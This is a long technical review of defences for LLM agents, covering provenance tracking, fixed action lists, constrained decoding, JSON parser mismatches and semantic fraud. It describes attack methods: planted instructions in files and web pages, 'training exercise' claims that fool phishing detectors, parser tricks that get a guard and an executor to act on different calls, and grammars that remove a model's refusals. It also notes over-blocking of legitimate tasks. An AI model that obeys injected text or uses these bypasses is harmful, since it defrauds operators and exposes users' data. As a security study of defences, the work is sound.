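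With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file, so the payment went through. Without `endorse`, the language blocks this attack, but the two models tested that way completed 5 or 6 fewer of their 48 runs. The theorems hold only if the developer has labelled every source correctly, and a model can still write a plan that endorses too much.

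### Checking plans before they run

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies just before it happens, so a plan may run for several minutes and then fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the first tool call. Its software converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps the plan could take and their possible orders. A program called a model checker then tests every path through this map against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan.

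This allows rules about the whole task. The shop could require an employee's approval before any refund, or require the agent to resolve or escalate every complaint it opens. CaMeL's policies can't naturally express the second rule, because no single call breaks it. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed most of these plans to get past CaMeL, so the test shows what the new rules can express, not how often real plans break them.

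CaMeLoT can't check facts that emerge only while the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a file. It covered 22 of the 28 trust policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo and left the rest to CaMeL. The researchers also ran both systems on the 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26, which is further evidence that its policies block legitimate work.

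Programming languages can also use types to track where a value came from. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes programs in Haskell, a language with strict types. A developer can define a type that only one approved function can create. The shop could have a `RecordedCard` type that comes only from the order database, and a refund function that accepts only that type. A plan that used a card number from a customer's message would then fail the type check before it ran.

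On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 standard attacks without any policy. The attack texts used to test FIDES and CaMeL may therefore no longer test a defence well. To simulate an attack that always fools the model, the researchers forced any part of the agent that read a planted instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none did with them. The policies also reduced the tasks Claude Opus 4.7 completed under attack from 523 to 351 out of 735.

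### FIDES in Microsoft's software

Microsoft has released an experimental, Python-only version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Each piece of content is labeled trusted or untrusted and given a secrecy level of public, private or user identity, which covers personal details and passwords. Combined content takes the strictest label of its parts. Developers can set the software to block a call that breaks a rule, ask the user for approval, or allow the call but record the violation.

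Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A public report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post them as a comment. Reading the file makes the conversation private, and the comment tool accepts only public content, so the software stops the comment even if the model follows the instruction.

The documented labels don't record a value's type. Everything the quarantined model returns is labeled untrusted, so a one-bit answer gets the same label as a page of text. Once untrusted text enters the planner's conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the text. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and is considering labels for individual messages.

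The default settings also guard against untrusted data better than they guard against leaks. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats it as untrusted, which is cautious, and as public, which is the least restrictive secrecy level. Data from an unlabelled customer database could therefore pass the secrecy check and end up in a public comment. A developer who handles private data should change that default or label every source.

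## Fixed lists of actions and typed tool calls

Provenance checks can block a dangerous call after an agent proposes it. A developer can also rule out many dangerous calls before the agent starts by fixing which actions it can take or their order.

### Choosing from a fixed list

In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one or more actions from a list the developer wrote in advance, and it never sees the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot with three actions. It can fetch a link to the customer's last order, send the customer to the password change page, or send them to the page for changing payment details.

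Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the order record. Ordinary software fetches the link and shows it to the customer, so the model never reads the record and can't follow the instruction. The pattern gives complete protection against injections in anything the actions return.

The model has to read the customer's message. If the customer pastes in text that an attacker wrote, that text can make the model pick the wrong action, though only one from the list. Every action therefore has to be safe for any customer to trigger at any time. Cancelling an order passes this test only if software confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The refund assistant's "approve" action fails it because a dishonest customer gains from triggering it.

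The pattern also limits what the agent can do for honest users. One version compares each message with a list of expected requests and carries out the closest match, so it turns away customers whose requests the developers didn't foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that finds and organises computer files. A fixed set of commands makes it "trivially immune" to prompt injection, but leaves most of the work to whoever writes the commands and mostly removes the assistant's ability to search by meaning.

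### Fixing the steps in advance

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent read results, but it must commit to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, with the text still to be written.

A stranger's calendar invitation might contain an instruction to delete the inbox or forward the schedule to someone else. The agent can't do either, because its plan contains no deletion and already names the recipient. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that data can't change which steps a program runs.

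The invitation can still change the text of the email, since the agent writes it after reading the calendar. For example, it could make the agent tell the boss that a meeting has moved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a user asks for a reply to an attacker's email. A hidden instruction could get the assistant to search for more private information and conceal it in the reply. The guarantee covers the choice and order of tools and any inputs already in the plan, but not those the agent fills in later. It also holds only if the user's request contains no planted text.

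Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the pattern to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely determine its steps. But some requests need a flexible plan. For example, to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are from past meetings or emails, so the plan can't list the recipients in advance. An attacker who can influence those records may be able to add a recipient.

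### When one action takes free text

A list of actions is only as restrictive as its broadest member. Suppose an agent has nine harmless actions and a tenth that runs shell commands. The shell is the text interface to a computer's operating system, so the agent can read files, delete them or send them elsewhere by passing that action a single string.

Restricting the agent to one command may not help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a file-search command can run arbitrary code if the software doesn't clean the model's text before using it. It is safer for the software to pass a typed value to the search function without going through the shell.

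Similarly, a database query field that accepts any text lets the agent read or change whatever its database account can reach. The shop can limit the account to reading certain tables, but one query could still return every customer in them. With a template, the shop writes the query itself and the model supplies only an order number. The software then has to check that this customer is allowed to see that order.

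A tool that fetches web pages can also leak data, because the address it requests can contain customer details, as in the chatbot attack described earlier. The shop could use trusted software to number the permitted links and have the model return a number instead of an address.

Some actions, such as writing an email, need free text, but the developer can still restrict the recipient, as a FIDES policy can.

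### Harmless actions that combine

Removing free text does not make every sequence of actions safe. Suppose a user asks the file assistant to move all tax documents into one folder, and the assistant commits to using only a search command and a move command. The task needs both, and neither looks dangerous. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an instruction planted in a file could make the assistant search for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

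A developer can't review every sequence individually. An agent that takes six steps, choosing each from 12 actions, can follow 12^6, or about 3 million, different sequences, before counting different inputs. The developer needs either a rule that covers every sequence or a design that limits how far one file can influence the rest.

For the file assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer the design they use for finding invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only a category, so a malicious file can at worst end up in the wrong folder.

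### Enforcing rules over time

Robot navigation is an example of how to enforce a rule over a sequence of actions. Some navigation models choose each movement from a short list, such as moving forward or turning left. No movement on the list is dangerous everywhere, but several in a row can take the robot into a room it should avoid.

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) enforces such rules by masking actions the way constrained decoding masks tokens. It expresses the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold, or must hold until something else happens. For example, a robot may have to stay out of certain areas, visit one area before entering another, or never return to an area after leaving it.

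At each step, a simple motion model predicts where each available action would take the robot. Software checks each predicted path against the rule and masks any action that would break it. A softer version makes safer actions more likely without ruling out any action.

Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions on three navigation models in simulated homes. The table gives the results for the rule against entering certain areas. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the rule, then the percentage that completed the task.

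| Navigation model | No enforcement | Strict masking | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Flare | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

Strict masking seems to lower SPOC's task success by ten percentage points, but some of its successes without enforcement broke the rule. Without enforcement, SPOC obeyed the rule in 72% of runs, so it can't have completed the task while obeying the rule in more than 72%. With strict masking, it did both in 72.5%. The other two models also did better with masking on this comparison. For the rules about visiting order and not returning, strict masking lowered task success by 4.5 to 9.5 points, and the figures don't always show whether the share of runs that both obeyed the rule and completed the task rose or fell.

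Kapoor and colleagues also tried a standard alternative, which lets the model choose any action and replaces forbidden ones with a default, such as turning on the spot. This also prevented every violation, but its task completion rate was up to 5 percentage points lower than with strict masking. Masking preserves the model's ranking of the remaining actions.

Masking can also further reduce safety violations in models that have already had safety training. SafeVLA is a robot model trained to avoid fragile and dangerous objects. Strict masking cut its score for safety violations from 0.205 to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%.

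The strict version's guarantee depends on knowing where the robot is and predicting where it will go. Small random errors in the robot's movement made it break the rules slightly more often. All these tests were in simulation, where the software has the robot's accurate position.

Checking only one step ahead can't enforce a deadline. If a robot must reach a charger within 60 steps, no single movement breaks the rule until it is too late to get there. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) add a backup controller designed only to satisfy the rule. The software simulates taking each proposed action and then switching to the backup controller, and it allows the action only if the controller could still meet the deadline.

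Yüksel and Aksaray tested a rule that required a robot to visit three areas within 180 steps and avoid two others. The navigation models had no information about the rule and never satisfied it on their own. When the rule was enforced, they satisfied it in all 200 runs of every configuration. Depending on the backup controller, task success fell from 81.5% to 71.5% or 59.0% with SPOC, and from 100% to 99.0% or 95.5% with FLaRe. The method guarantees compliance if the motion model is correct and the controller can satisfy the rule from the starting position.

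A shop's agent could follow rules about the order of steps without a motion model, because a log of its past calls records what it has already done. "Escalate" could act as the backup controller for deadlines. For example, if the agent must deal with every complaint within ten steps, software could force an escalation on the tenth.

### Enforcing rules on generated code

Constrained decoding can also enforce safety rules on programs that a model writes. It works best when software can check each rule against a complete list.

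Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Because they often invent the same names repeatedly, an attacker can register one and fill it with malicious code. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by watching for commands that install packages. When the model starts to write a package name, PackMonitor allows only tokens that can lead to a name on an approved list. It compiles the list in advance because PyPI, the main registry for Python, has more than 700,000 packages.

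PackMonitor reduced the share of invented packages to zero for all five models tested, including one that started at 11.6%. It added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response and did not lower scores on a standard coding test. But the list proves only that a package exists. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developer copies the registry, the malicious package will be on the list. A list of reviewed packages would give better protection.

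Most security rules concern what a program does, which is harder to check while the model is still writing it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points out that a program that hasn't yet cleaned a user's input may do so later, so software can't determine whether the unfinished program is insecure.

Other mistakes, such as dividing by a number that might be zero, can't be fixed by adding more code afterwards. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to stop a model from writing C programs that divide by zero, use a variable before giving it a value, or follow a null pointer, which is one that doesn't point to anything.

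Their software translates the unfinished program into logical conditions and uses a solver, a tool for deciding such conditions, to check whether any valid completion exists. It allows the division only if the solver can establish that the divisor isn't zero, for example because earlier code already checks this. Maghera and colleagues proved that the method blocks exactly the right tokens if the solver always gives a correct answer. Real solvers sometimes can't decide, in which case the software can either reject the token, which may block good code, or continue and check again later.

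An earlier method used constraints that its developers wrote by hand for each of the 91 programming tasks in CodeGuard+, a 2024 security test, based on the weakness each task might produce. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, these constraints lowered the share of Llama3-8B's programs that worked on the first attempt from 82.20% to 72.21%. A later re-evaluation found that the method did little or nothing to improve the security of code from another model, Mistral, and sometimes made it less secure.

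*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) combined these constraints with steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. This raised the share of working programs by 6.9 percentage points over constraints alone, and the share of secure, working programs by 1.8 points. But rules written for particular tasks don't carry over to new ones, so a developer can't rely on them for a general coding assistant.

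Static analysers, which search code for known signs of weakness without running it, offer general rules. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) run an analyser after each line the model writes. If it raises an alert, their software deletes the line, adds the alert to the model's instructions and has the model continue from there. This is weaker than masking because the model can still repeat the mistake.

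The share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4% on tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. On another test set, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the method had little to correct.

Counting alerts also made the method look better than it was. On the first set of tasks, methods that used an analyser produced significantly more programs that worked and raised no alerts in all 12 comparisons. When security was judged independently, the gain was significant in only two of them. Developers who enforce a rule therefore need a separate test of whether the code is secure.

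An alert can also conflict with the task. In a third test set, the instructions required a server to accept outside connections, and the analyser flagged the setting that allows them. Although their instructions gave priority to the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which broke the program. Blocking the setting during decoding would have prevented the models from writing a correct program.

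### Checking the call that runs

Every check on a tool call depends on the tool carrying out the same call that the software checked. In many agents, one program (the guard) approves the call and another (the executor) runs it. Both receive the call as JSON text and must parse it into fields and values.

The JSON standard leaves some choices open, such as what to do if a field name appears twice. If the guard and the executor handle such a case differently, the guard can approve a refund for one order while the executor refunds another. The log will usually show the order that the guard approved, so a later review will find nothing wrong.

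Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, tested 17 configurations of parsers and validators, the programs that check a call against its schema. Of 55 pairs of parsers in real use, 43 read at least one test input differently. In a simulated airline service, an attacker who controlled a program between the model and the guard used such a difference so that the guard approved cancelling the user's own reservation, but the service cancelled another customer's.

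Differences also arise without an attacker. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected 4,693 distinct tool schemas from 106 servers that offer tools to agents. Components interpreted 558 of them (11.9%) differently. For 17 schemas, some validators accepted the schema itself as valid and others rejected it. For the other 541, the executor received different inputs depending on whether a component filled in default values. Such a difference is a security problem only if the guard's decision depends on the affected value.

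An attacker who can only plant text for the model to read has fewer opportunities. None of the ten models tested put an ambiguous field name into the structure of a tool call. But some tools accept a string of JSON and parse it later. When the researchers asked models to copy a set of values into such a string, the models usually copied the ambiguous parts too. A free-text field can therefore reintroduce ambiguity that the model and the provider's software had otherwise removed.

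Three common defences failed. Strict validation didn't help because the ambiguous calls fitted the schema. Parsing each call twice and comparing the results missed cases that both parsers interpreted the same way but the executor or the guard interpreted differently. When a defence checked the call and then forwarded the original text, the executor could still interpret that text differently.

The defence that worked has four steps:

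1. Software parses the original call once, including any field that the approved schema marks as containing JSON.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in the defaults.
3. The guard checks the result.
4. The executor runs that same result instead of parsing the original text again.

If the executor is on another computer, the guard has to turn the approved call back into text to send it. It uses canonical form, the one agreed way to write each call, and adds a cryptographic seal tied to that call. The executor checks the seal before it runs anything.

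Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tried 7,412 crafted inputs against these defences. In a test with one guard and one executor, 361 of the inputs triggered the attacker's action when there was no defence. Strict validation let 352 through, and checking the input but forwarding its original text let through all 361. Parsing each input only once stopped every crafted input with each of six executors and blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls. Some attacks succeeded when the researchers left out any one of the seal, the removal of extra fields or the parsing of JSON inside strings.

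A provider's strict mode controls only what the model generates, not what another program changes afterwards, so it doesn't replace this defence. A human approver has the same weakness as an automated guard if the approval screen shows one interpretation of the call and the executor uses another.

Forbidding extra fields also protects against a malicious tool. In one test, a server copied the schema of a legitimate file-reading tool and added a required field. A note that the agent read explained what to put there, and the models entered the name of the user's computer in 29 of 30 trials. The guard approved these calls because it checked them against the legitimate schema, which allowed extra fields, as did every schema in the survey. When the researchers set `additionalProperties` to false, as in the refund schema, and replayed 207 calls with an added field, the guard rejected them all.

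The researchers' version of the defence doesn't check the type of each value or support schemas that offer alternative sets of fields. A shop that used it would still need an ordinary validator, which should check the parsed call that the executor will run.

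## Valid values that are false

A fraudulent refund can pass every check on format, source and parsing. Suppose a customer who received a working lamp writes that it arrived smashed, and the refund assistant returns "approve" based on that claim. The shop's software finds "approve" on its list of allowed answers and refunds the card in the order record, so the shop loses the price of the lamp even though every safeguard worked as designed.

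This is a semantic attack. The output has the right type and comes through the right channel, but it is wrong because someone misled the model that produced it. (A misaligned model could return the same false value on purpose.)

Fraudsters already do this to shops. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) describes a surge in refund claims that use AI-generated pictures as evidence of defects. The trade publication Digiday reports that fraudsters also forge shipping receipts for products they never sent back.

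Numbers and Booleans are just as vulnerable to deceptive input. A seller can post a glowing review of its own faulty product, and a model that scores reviews from 0 to 10 will accurately report strong support, even though the review is a lie. A criminal can describe a fake login page as a security training exercise, and a model asked whether the page is phishing may answer "false".

### Harm without an instruction

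Typed handoffs keep instructions away from the privileged model, but false information can do harm without containing any instructions. In the revised version of *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model because these don't change the model's underlying task. For example, a deceived shopping agent still tries to buy the right shirt, but it has bad information.

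FIDES has the same limit. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. A quarantined model writes the summary, and one email contains an instruction to leave it empty. If the model does so, FIDES sends the empty summary to the right person, as planned. A stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted sources, but that would also block every accurate summary of emails from untrusted senders.

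AgentDojo includes an attack that makes an AI travel agent tell the user that a particular place is gorgeous and worth a visit. Costa and colleagues did not count such cases as real injections, because the attack changes the agent's text but not its plan, and no private data leaks. But someone choosing a hotel is using the agent to get a recommendation. Costa and colleagues suggest showing the user that the text came from an untrusted source, or blocking it.

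### Prompt injection or ordinary fraud

Researchers disagree about what to call these attacks. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where customers talk service agents into concessions they aren't entitled to. Jacob and colleagues would not apply the term to a customer who simply lies.

One way to distinguish ordinary fraud from prompt injection is to ask whether the model's answer would be right if the attacker's text were true. If the lamp had arrived smashed, "approve" would be correct, so the false story is ordinary fraud aimed at a model instead of an employee. An order to output "approve" produces the wrong answer whatever happened to the lamp, so it is prompt injection. The email that causes an empty summary is also prompt injection by this test. Both fraud and prompt injection can produce a valid value that is false.

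Developers can train a model to ignore orders in a customer's message, but that defence doesn't work against false claims about the lamp, because the refund assistant has to consider the customer's account to do its job.

False evidence can also mislead a model where instructions fail. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They put pages promoting a chosen product or service into the search results and counted an attack as successful if the model recommended it.

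| What the planted pages contained | Average success |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction | 0.3% |
| A hidden false claim | 2.4% |
| One source that looked authoritative | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An authoritative source and two others that cited it | 37.2% |

The top two rows are the cleanest comparison because they share the same visible page and hiding places. The bottom two rows replaced three search results instead of one, which accounts for some of their advantage. Across all the attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 31.4% of the time.

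OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In its example, an email written as a follow-up to a meeting about staff restructuring says the assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside service. The attack worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. Filters for malicious text usually miss such messages because spotting them is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filters often lack the necessary context.

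OpenAI concludes that developers should limit what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead that worker sometimes, so other systems cap refunds and flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the same job would need and apply those to the agent.

Employees vary, so a story that fools one may not fool the next. But if a shop runs the same model on every claim, a story that works once will probably work many times. Such a shop needs a cap on total automatic refunds as well as one for each customer.

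### Phishing detectors

Limiting a model to a one-bit answer gives little protection when the attacker supplies the evidence, as a test of phishing detection shows. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) gave four models from 2025 the code, a screenshot and the web address of fake login pages. Each model had to return a Boolean for whether the page was phishing, along with its reasons. They copied the login pages of ten well-known brands and planted one of 25 messages in one of eight places on each page, which made 2,000 pages. The task was otherwise easy because the addresses were random letters, and without the planted messages every model identified every page as phishing.

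The most effective technique was to claim that the page was for education, research or security training. With a basic prompt, such claims defeated GPT-5 58.3% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 97.3% of the time. Koide and colleagues classify this as prompt injection, but it resembles the broken-lamp story, because "not phishing" could be the right answer if the page really were a harmless training exercise.

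Their defence, InjectDefuser, has three parts. It marks the page's content as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions or excuses there. It looks up the genuine web addresses of the brand the page appears to belong to. It checks the model's answer against a schema. The table compares InjectDefuser with the basic prompt on the 2,000 test pages, on 225 altered copies of 25 real phishing sites, and on 250 ordinary websites that a detector should not flag.

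| Model | Attack success, test pages: basic / defended | Attack success, real sites: basic / defended | False alarms, ordinary sites: basic / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% / 0.3% | 52.0% / 8.9% | 1.6% / 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% / 26.1% | 70.2% / 25.8% | 5.2% / 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% / 61.7% | 77.8% / 48.0% | 2.0% / 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% / 36.7% | 67.1% / 20.4% | 6.5% / 25.2% |

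GPT-5 improved without raising more false alarms. Gemma's gain is less impressive, because with the defence it also flagged a quarter of ordinary websites. A longer prompt with detailed advice on spotting phishing cut successful attacks on GPT-5's test pages to 10.1% but raised them to 76.2% for Grok 4 Fast.

These rates count refusals, malformed answers and false verdicts as successful attacks. Constrained decoding would remove the malformed answers but not the false verdicts. Koide and colleagues also tested a narrower task, in which a model only had to decide whether a page asked for login details. Planted text still succeeded between 2.5% and 25% of the time, though the test used just 40 pages.

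The table may understate the risk from a determined attacker, because the researchers did not adapt their messages to the defence. They also searched for such attacks on real phishing sites and found no clear examples.

### Many sources and the median

One defense against semantic attacks is to combine several sources so that no single false one determines the result. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent does this by taking the median review score.

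Suppose a poor product has nine honest reviews, scored 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The median is 3. The seller then adds fake reviews, each scored 10.

| Honest reviews | Fake reviews | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |

One fake review in ten barely moves the median. As long as honest reviews outnumber fake ones, the median can't go above the highest honest score. Once fake reviews outnumber honest ones, the seller can set the median to any score. If the product has only one review, the seller can do this with a single fake account.

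Because the privileged model also receives the number of reviews, it can give less weight to a small sample. This helps with the last row of the table but can make the row above it worse, because ten fake reviews make the sample look more reliable. The shop could accept reviews only from customers whose purchases appear in its own records. The seller would then have to buy its own product at least once for each fake review.

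The median also protects the result only if the quarantined model scores each review separately, as it does in the shopping agent.

Search agents face the same problem but don't have a shop's purchase records. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more sources supported the false claim, but repeating the same source made no difference. The models were right to ignore repetition, but they treated sources that looked different as independent, even though one attacker can write all of them.

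In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents with similar false evidence about invented brands. They kept each false claim and the number of planted pages fixed, but varied whether the pages only stated the claim, worked it into a buying guide, or backed it with fake ratings and certificates. The agents were worse at recognising the false evidence when the pages appeared to offer more support for the claim.

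Telling the agents to be cautious made them check more often, but those that had already accepted a false claim rarely dropped it after checking. General suspicion can also cause false alarms. In a side test on add-on software for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine product, in 8 of 10 cases where there was no attack.

### Records the attacker can't edit

A single reliable record can be more useful than many reviews. If a customer claims that a parcel never arrived, the shop can ask the carrier for its delivery record. It has to get the record directly, because a receipt or police report supplied by the customer may be forged. Ordinary software should compare the record with the claim, because a model might believe a customer who says the record is out of date.

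*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such checks help. Simulated customers used plausible stories to persuade a shop's agent to take actions that its written policy explicitly forbade, such as sending a refund to a new gift card at an outside email address. The customers couldn't see the policy, but they changed tactics when the agent resisted. Failure rates for six models ranged from 28.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48.4% for Mistral Large 3. These rates also count cases where the agent resisted the forbidden request but didn't provide the legitimate service the customer then asked for.

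Software checks based on the shop's policy and database cut the average failure rate from 39.3% to 30.9%. They could miss violations that were evident only from the conversation, such as a caller mentioning that the account belongs to a relative. A second model that read the whole conversation did slightly better, at 29.9%. But the software checks improved a combined measure of refusing attacks and handling matching honest requests by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second model.

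Some records are accurate but easy for an attacker to build up. In another version of the test, the customer completed an honest request before starting the attack, and the average failure rate without defences rose to 56.3%. A shop that trusts customers with a clean history has a similar weakness, since a fraudster can make a few honest purchases first.

Often the fact that matters isn't recorded anywhere. The carrier knows that the lamp arrived, but not whether it was broken. The shop can create a record by requiring the customer to return the lamp for warehouse staff to inspect. It then has to pay for shipping and handling, which may cost more than a cheap lamp is worth.

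### Confirming costly actions

When no record settles the question, the shop can have a person confirm the decision. That person should be someone who would bear the loss or act for those who would, so it would not help to ask a customer to confirm their own refund. It makes sense for a user to confirm that an assistant may send out their private data. When ChatGPT detects that a link or request would pass information from the conversation to a third party, it asks the user to confirm, or sometimes blocks the transfer.

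The person also needs evidence that the model didn't have, because an employee who sees only the same forged photograph may make the same mistake. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, suggests that merchants ask for a second photo angle or a short video and check the account for repeated damage claims. It notes that a fraudster can produce a convincing image or complaint in minutes, while the merchant may need staff time, warehouse records and carrier data to check it.

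The shop can't review every claim. If it receives 1,000 claims a day and each takes six minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 100 hours of work a day. Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them without thinking. If 5% of claims are for more than £100, reviewing only those takes five hours a day. Fraudsters may respond by claiming £99, so the shop also has to add up each customer's smaller claims.

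Confirmation is least useful when the false value hides something, because a user who receives an empty or misleading summary doesn't know what is missing. A label showing that the summary depends on untrusted emails at least gives the user a reason to open them before making an important decision.

### Making mistakes cheap to reverse

Suppose 5% of the shop's approvals are fraudulent, the average refund is £40, and a six-minute review costs £1.50 in wages. If the shop can never recover the money, the expected loss is:

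```
expected loss per approval = share fraudulent × share not recovered × amount
                           = 0.05 × 1 × £40 = £2
```

A review that caught every fraud would be worth its cost. But if the shop pays refunds as store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, it may not need to review as many claims. If it recovers 80% of the money it pays on fraudulent claims, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 0.2 × £40 = £0.40, so reviewing the average claim no longer pays. The smallest refund worth reviewing rises from £30 to £150. The 5% fraud rate may rise, however, since easy refunds attract more fraudsters.

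The shop can reverse only the mistakes it notices. It needs later evidence, such as an inspection of the returned lamp, and has to keep the credit cancellable until then. Honest customers may also object to receiving credit instead of money.

The law may also limit a business's ability to reverse a decision. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses whether a business must honour what its customer service chatbot promises. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the answer depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, not only on what it allowed the chatbot to do. Even a three-way enum can lead to a promise if "approve" triggers a letter saying the refund is final. The shop would be safer calling the refund provisional until it has inspected the lamp.

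If a phishing detector wrongly blocks a legitimate website, the owner can appeal and the operator can unblock it. Clearing a fake bank page is harder to undo, because a victim may enter a password within seconds. The operator could therefore block doubtful pages until someone has checked them, as long as false alarms are rare enough for its staff to handle.

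## When the user writes the schema: refusals and misuse

The customer who lies about a lamp wants an answer that the refund assistant is allowed to give. Other users want something it should never produce, such as malware or instructions for making a weapon. An operator can write a schema that rules out these harmful answers, but a user who controls the schema can write one that leaves the model no way to refuse.

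### What an operator's schema prevents

A service that returns only labels can't write out the recipe for a poison, however well a jailbreak works.

Labels can still help someone who already has a candidate answer. Suppose a company's service labels messages as spam or not spam. A spammer can submit one draft after another until the service returns "not spam". Each label carries only one bit, but the spammer has already written the message and only needs to know whether it will get through. The company can limit how many messages each account can test, or hide the label from whoever wrote the message.

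A free-text `reason` field would remove this protection, because a jailbroken model could write anything in it. A fixed list of reasons, such as "damaged" or "late", would tell employees most of what they need without this risk. If the shop needs free text, it can show the field only to employees, so the customer gains nothing from it. Anthropic's service rejects schemas that set a maximum text length, so the shop would have to cut off long reasons in its own code.

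### How a grammar excludes refusals

Programmers who connect directly to a provider's service write both the prompt and the schema. So do people who download a model's weights and run it on their own computers.

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, state the resulting problem formally. Let *R* be the set of refusals, such as "I cannot assist with that", and let *L(G)* be the set of outputs that a grammar *G* allows. If *G* describes the programming language Python, a refusal in English is generally not a valid output:

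```
R ∩ L(G) = ∅              no refusal is a valid output
P(refusal under G) = 0    so the model can't produce one
```

Safety training usually teaches a model to put almost all its probability on refusals when a request is harmful. If the user's schema doesn't allow refusals, the constrained decoding engine sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a model would refuse 98% of the time, write harmful code 1.5% of the time and write harmless code 0.5% of the time. If the schema removes the refusals and leaves the other proportions unchanged, the model will write harmful code 75% of the time. Training that only makes refusals more likely doesn't control how the remaining 2% is split between harmful and harmless code.

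If a JSON schema includes a free-text field, the model can still write a refusal there. But the schema can also fix the text before that field, and models tend to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. The model refused direct requests for harmful help with a probability of almost 100%, and requiring JSON alone roughly halved that. When the schema also fixed part of the answer, direct refusals disappeared from the model's likely next words, although other safe replies remained likely until the researchers added further pressure. Their explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which the schema can set in advance.

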